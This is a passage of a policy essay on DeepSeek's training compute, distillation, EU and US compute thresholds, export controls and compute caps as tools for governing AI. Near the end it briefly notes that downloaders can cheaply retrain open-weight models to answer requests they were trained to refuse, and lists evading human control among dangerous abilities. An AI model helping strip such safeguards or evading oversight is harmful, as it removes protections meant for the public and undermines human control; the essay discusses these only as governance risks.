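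The same error affects their estimate of DeepSeek's efficiency. They find that some developers get up to 61 times as much from their compute as small developers do, while DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much. If they overstated the compute of every DeepSeek model as much as V3's, DeepSeek's true figure would be about 40. It is probably lower, because DeepSeek has also released ordinary models, whose compute they counted correctly. Even without this error, the 95% range for the 2.3 estimate runs from about 0.6 to 8, so the study doesn't establish that DeepSeek's efficiency differs from that of small developers.

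### What teacher models do to the estimates

Microsoft and Nvidia, the top two developers in Mertens and colleagues' ranking, both made small models with the help of larger ones. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text written by OpenAI's models. When a data set includes only the small model's training compute, the larger model's contribution looks like skill on the part of the small model's developer.

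They report, as one of their main examples, that the least compute any major developer needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for lucky guesses, fell fiftyfold, from 1.3 × 10²³ operations for a Google model to 2.5 × 10²¹ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. But Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and training the smaller version to imitate it. The parent had trained on 8 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, nearly 300 times the figure recorded for Minitron. With the parent's training included, Minitron took nearly six times as much compute as the Google model.

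Counting all of the parent model's training compute toward one small model overstates the small model's total, because Nvidia made other models from the same parent. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the same question about large models that write training text for smaller ones, and leaves it open. The answer depends on what the figure is for. A developer who can download the larger model or buy its output needs only enough compute to train the smaller one. An estimate of the compute needed to reach a level of ability if no stronger model existed has to include the larger model's training too.

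Ho and colleagues left distilled models out for this reason. Including them could also distort the result by making small models look too good for their compute, which would flatten the line relating ability to compute and lower k. If k were 0.12 instead of 0.168, the same yearly rise in b would imply a twelvefold fall in compute each year instead of sixfold. Ho and colleagues suspect something may be wrong with the third Llama generation, which has a k of 0.12, although as far as they know Meta didn't distil those models.

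### Cheap followers and expensive leaders

When a given level of performance takes less compute to reach, the top companies don't spend less. Amodei illustrates this with invented figures, in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If a new technique doubles efficiency, reaching 60% takes only $50 million. A company with $100 million could save $50 million, or spend the full amount and reach about 66%. Amodei argues that companies choose the better model because it is worth so much more to them. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that spending had risen faster than costs had fallen.

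Suppose the leading developer's training compute grows fivefold a year, while the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls fourfold. If the leader trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, a follower can match it a year later with 2.5 × 10²⁵. By then the leader is using 5 × 10²⁶, twenty times as much as the follower. To match that newer model a year later, the follower will need 1.25 × 10²⁶. Staying a year behind therefore takes five times as much compute each year, even though matching any particular model takes less and less.

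DeepSeek's training compute grew only about 2.2-fold a year between V3 and V4-Pro. It could keep up perhaps in part because the best models didn't use much more compute for a while, even though the largest training runs did. Epoch AI found that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Companies were improving them through reasoning training instead, which Epoch roughly estimated could replace nine tenths of the pretraining. In its example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of ordinary post-training is no better than one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning training. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

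That saving could last only while post-training was a small part of the budget, so Epoch AI expected compute to start growing again and GPT-6 to need more of it than GPT-4.5. The guesses of over 10²⁷ operations for 2026 suggest that it has.

If the leading models of spring 2026 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations, V4-Pro had less than 1% of their pretraining compute. At the rates in the example above, a follower with that share should be about 20 months behind, but CAISI measured a lag of only eight months. The leaders may have used far less compute than outsiders guess. Otherwise, DeepSeek must have been well ahead of the trend in efficiency or have benefited substantially from other companies' models. The public figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

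## What this means for governing AI through compute

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies make and few own in large numbers. Governments can count chips and block their sale much more easily than they can track or restrict ideas and data, and they can require developers to report large training runs. Limiting or monitoring chips should therefore limit who can build dangerous systems, but only while building them takes more compute than people outside the controls can get. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 2,048 chips in under two months, which is evidence about how long such controls can work.

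### More followers and stronger leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, worked out the general problem a year before V3. They describe the performance p that a developer gets for i dollars in two steps:

p = f(h(i))

Here h converts dollars into operations and f converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve h, and better algorithms improve f. Either improvement makes a fixed level of performance cost less, so more people can afford it (the access effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Either improvement also lets a fixed budget buy a better model, and the largest spenders get further ahead (the performance effect).

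In one example, a large company, a smaller one and an individual all start below the level needed for some new ability. As efficiency rises, the large company reaches that level first, then the smaller one and finally the individual. By then the large company is far beyond it. DeepSeek was like the smaller company in December 2024, when V3 roughly matched GPT-4o and OpenAI was already announcing o3.

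The leaders' advantage shrinks on tasks with a ceiling, because they have little left to gain while followers keep improving. School competition mathematics now looks like such a task, since V4-Pro scores almost as high as GPT-5.5. Pilz and colleagues also expected new methods to spread slowly because the leading companies had stopped publishing them. But DeepSeek published its methods in detail, which helps other followers and also lets the leaders apply the same methods with far more chips.

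### Where the legal thresholds fall

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is as capable as the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its developer must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. US rules have used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above that threshold, until President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California used the same threshold in its September 2025 law on frontier models.

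The costs below assume V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour:

| Threshold | Operations | Multiple of V3's pretraining | Cost of such a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 0.03 | $0.16 million |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 3 | $16 million |
| US rules | 10²⁶ | 30 | $162 million |

DeepSeek could have trained V3 on three times as much text and still stayed below the EU's upper compute threshold. GPT-4o was about as capable as V3, but its training probably used nearly four times the threshold amount, so the presumption of systemic risk would apply only to GPT-4o.

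V4-Pro's training compute, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, is only 3% below the 10²⁵ threshold. That figure leaves out attention and post-training, and attention alone added about 13% for V3, so V4-Pro's total may well be above the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so an honest estimate could fall on either side.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models on the EU market before August 2025, which would include V3 and R1, have until August 2027 to comply. The EU postponed many of the Act's other duties in 2026, but the National Law Review reports that those for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

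In spring 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons, for *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, that many models probably exceeded the compute threshold already and that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He thought the threshold should change over time and that capability tests should supplement it. No single threshold can both exempt models that are no longer exceptional, which requires raising it, and cover efficient ones like V3, which requires lowering it.

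Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one. A fixed threshold becomes a less reliable measure of what a model can do as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, training that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take under 4 × 10²³ in 2026 and cost about $600,000 on the same assumptions as the table.

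The EU AI Act allows the Commission to designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The law firm Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider DeepSeek's app for designation. Designation handles efficient models better than any compute threshold can, but someone first has to establish what the model can do. By then, thousands of people may have downloaded an open-weight model.

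### What counts towards the threshold

The European Commission (2025) published guidelines in July on how to add up training compute. The guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

| Computation | Counts towards 10²⁵? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
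| Training of an existing model whose parameters the developer builds on | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded answers | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | No |
| Training a teacher model used for distillation | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Training reward models, and testing the finished model | No |

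The largest gap for small models is that a student's compute total excludes the compute used to train its teacher. R1 needed roughly 3 × 10²⁰ operations to generate the 4.3 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to train its 32-billion-parameter student. Even if DeepSeek had discarded nine answers out of ten, generating them all would have taken less than a thousandth of the compute used to train the student's base model. Distillation can therefore make a model much more capable while adding almost nothing to its counted compute. A developer could in principle train a very large teacher, keep it private and release a strong student below the threshold, although the Commission could still designate the student.

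Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the guidelines differently and adds the original model's compute to a distilled version's total. That is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' annex, which lists the training of teacher models among the exclusions.

All operations count equally towards regulated compute, whatever their numerical precision, so 8-bit arithmetic made V3 cheaper to train without reducing its count. The annex also gives a version of the rule of six that uses total parameters, for models that use all their parameters on every token. V3 uses only some of its parameters on each token, so applying that version to it would wrongly give 6 × 10²⁵ operations, six times the EU line.

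The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the developer of a new model, with a developer's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. R1's own training stages used about 5% as many GPU-hours as V3's training, so another company that made R1 from a downloaded copy of V3-Base would not have taken on those duties.

Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, and the training it added makes up 85% of the model's total training compute. Kimi K2.5 is a later version of K2, whose pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. If that is the remaining 15%, Composer 2.5 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in total, twice the EU threshold. This assumes that Cursor's percentage refers to operations. If it refers to GPU-hours, the total would be lower, because reinforcement learning performs fewer operations per GPU-hour. Even so, Cursor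 may have crossed the threshold without a base model of its own, while DeepSeek's largest model is close to the threshold but still below it.

### The dispute over export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. After R1, some critics concluded that the controls had failed, because DeepSeek had come close to the frontier anyway. Others argued that the controls had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

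The second argument has some support in V3's design. DeepSeek worked hard to get around the H800's slow links, which exist only because of the rules. A Chinese technology blogger quoted in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek-V4* makes the same case for V4, whose software DeepSeek wrote to move more easily between Nvidia's and Chinese chips. But V3's largest saving in arithmetic came from its mixture-of-experts design, which increases the traffic between chips. Slow links therefore can't explain why DeepSeek chose that design, although a general shortage of chips might.

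Amodei gives the best-known defence of the export controls. The first rules allowed sales of the H800, and the US banned it only in October 2023, so DeepSeek probably bought its H800s legally before then. If so, V3 shows what a Chinese company could do with chips the rules had permitted. Amodei also argues that the controls were not meant to keep out a few tens of thousands of chips. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but hiding $100 billion is much harder, and a million chips may be difficult to move physically.

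His third argument is that efficiency makes chips more valuable, because companies spend the savings on better models. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought the controls would determine whether China could build it too, and that a temporary American lead might become lasting if such systems helped develop their successors.

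Amodei's premise that DeepSeek was not substantially more short of resources than American companies now looks doubtful. He based it on a guess that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the largest of those companies had. By Liang's leaked account, DeepSeek had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 chips for most of the period after V3. If so, the gap was tenfold or more, which makes scarcity a more plausible reason for DeepSeek's efficiency.

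Amodei's forecast that the gap would grow has held up better. Anthropic's Indiana data centre alone has about 35 times the computing power that Liang reported for DeepSeek in May 2026.

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said that a shortage of high-end compute limited how many requests V4-Pro could serve, and that it expected to cut prices once Huawei's new machines arrived. According to Chinese press reports translated by ChinaTalk, moving the training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's had contributed to the model's delay, and a training run had failed in mid-2025. DeepSeek had also postponed work on image generation, mainly because it lacked compute and cash. Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, which ChinaTalk equates to one week of American chip production after adjusting for quality.

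Chris McGuire, one of three fellows writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), concludes that the controls are working. He puts the American lead at about seven months and thinks closing the remaining loopholes could extend it to years. But he also cites US officials who say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Blackwell chips. If so, the controls limited how widely DeepSeek could offer V4 but didn't stop the company from training it.

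That outcome is unsurprising given how few chips pretraining needs. At V3's speed, 10,000 Hopper chips could complete V4-Pro's pretraining in about 33 days, and by Amodei's own argument the controls could never have kept out tens of thousands of chips. A shortage has more effect on the experiments before the final run and on serving users afterwards, because both need many more chips.

The seven-month lead doesn't settle the dispute either. Epoch AI measured the same average gap for 2023 to 2025, when the controls were in force nearly throughout. Nobody can observe how far China would have got without them. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no country can keep a lead at the frontier without superior access to compute. This is plausible, but they miscounted V3's parameters, which weakens their evidence.

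Michael Horowitz, another of the three fellows, argues that countries gain power by using AI widely, and that a cheap second-best model may be good enough for that. He therefore thinks the performance gap is the wrong thing to watch. He describes V4 as at least four times cheaper than its American competitors, and notes that Chinese models have more downloads than American ones on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. DeepSeek's chip shortage matters less for wide use, because companies outside China can run V4 on chips they are free to buy.

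Chip controls also don't stop a company from copying a rival's outputs, so Jessica Brandt, the third fellow, proposes sanctioning companies that distil American models without permission and adding them to the US trade restriction list.

### Whether a cap would slow new methods

Some researchers propose capping how much compute any developer may use. A cap would directly stop the largest training runs, but the compute needed for a dangerous ability could eventually fall below the cap. How soon that happened would depend on whether researchers could still invent more efficient methods.

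In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including some inherited from their predecessors. Barnett used the paper that introduced each innovation to estimate how many operations the experiments took and how powerful the hardware was. About half of the innovations would have been possible with hardware capped at 8 H100s, or with operations capped at the number used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

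The experiments that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which one GPU at V3's training speed could do in 32 hours. A cap on hardware would block different inventions than a cap on operations. ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among many GPUs, needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s but almost no operations, because its developers only had to show that it ran efficiently. A quarter of the innovations needed similarly few operations.

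Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, but this may understate how long a cap could delay a dangerous ability. Suppose the ability takes 10²⁶ operations, the cap is 10²⁴, and new methods cut the requirement threefold a year. The ability would fit under the cap after a little over four years. If the cap blocked half of the progress, so that the requirement fell only 1.7-fold a year, this would take more than eight years. However, Barnett gives every innovation equal weight, and the blocked half could contribute much more or much less than half of the gain.

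The estimates could also be wrong in either direction. They leave out failed experiments and most of the later checks that a method still works in large models. DeepSeek's published tests of three V3 techniques would have taken about 700,000 GPU-hours, or ten years on 8 GPUs. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. Barnett also excludes post-training, where R1 made its main advance, and everything closed companies developed in secret.

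Experiments are using more compute. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of arithmetic, the number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware capacity roughly doubled each year. If these trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take around 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s, and caps at that level might slow progress.

Barnett infers that export controls are unlikely to slow Chinese developers in inventing new methods, because China already has enough chips for that work. That fits DeepSeek's record, and it means controls have to work mainly by limiting what Chinese developers can do with their methods.

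### Dangers at a fixed level and at the frontier

Low-compute models matter much more for some dangers than for others. The danger from a model that can help someone make a biological weapon depends on what that model can do, so it remains when better models appear. Other dangers, such as one country gaining a military advantage, depend on having better AI than everyone else.

V3 changed little about dangers that depend on having more capable models than rivals. It came close to models that the leading developers were already replacing, and those developers could use its methods with far more compute. Amodei's case for export controls mostly concerns this kind of danger. Dangers that arise at a fixed level of capability depend on the cost of reaching that level, which is falling. If GPT-4o's level had been enough to cause a catastrophe, DeepSeek would have shown that a final training run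 costing under $6 million could reach it, given the earlier research.

Most dangerous abilities probably appear at the frontier first and then spread. Pilz and colleagues count hacking, help with biological weapons and evading human control among these abilities. Supervising a few large developers can therefore address the worst risks for a time and give governments a warning period before others catch up. Open-weight models trail the frontier by two to eight months on most 2026 estimates, so this period is short, but developers can lengthen it by testing their models well before release.

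Defenders can use that time if a stronger model helps them more than a weaker one helps attackers. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the leading companies' models to look for software flaws before others can exploit them, and open-weight models are six to seven months behind. Biology may favour the attacker, because even an excellent model may not find a cure for an agent that a weaker one helped to design. Some biological tools also need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues put the first version of AlphaFold at 10²⁰ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so rules for large general-purpose models would miss similar tools.

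Open weights shorten the process further, because a downloader needs no training compute. R1's parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so running it requires at least nine H100s. At $2 an hour each, they rent for about $18 an hour in total. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 fits on one. Users can retrain such models to answer requests that the developer trained them to refuse. This usually takes far less than a third of the original training compute, the threshold at which EU duties begin. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

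After a model is released, compute still limits how many copies someone can run. DeepSeek needed about 1,800 GPUs to serve its users in early 2025. An attacker who wanted thousands of AI agents working at once would need a data centre, or access to one, and governments have some chance of noticing that. The limit offers little protection when a single good answer is enough to cause harm.
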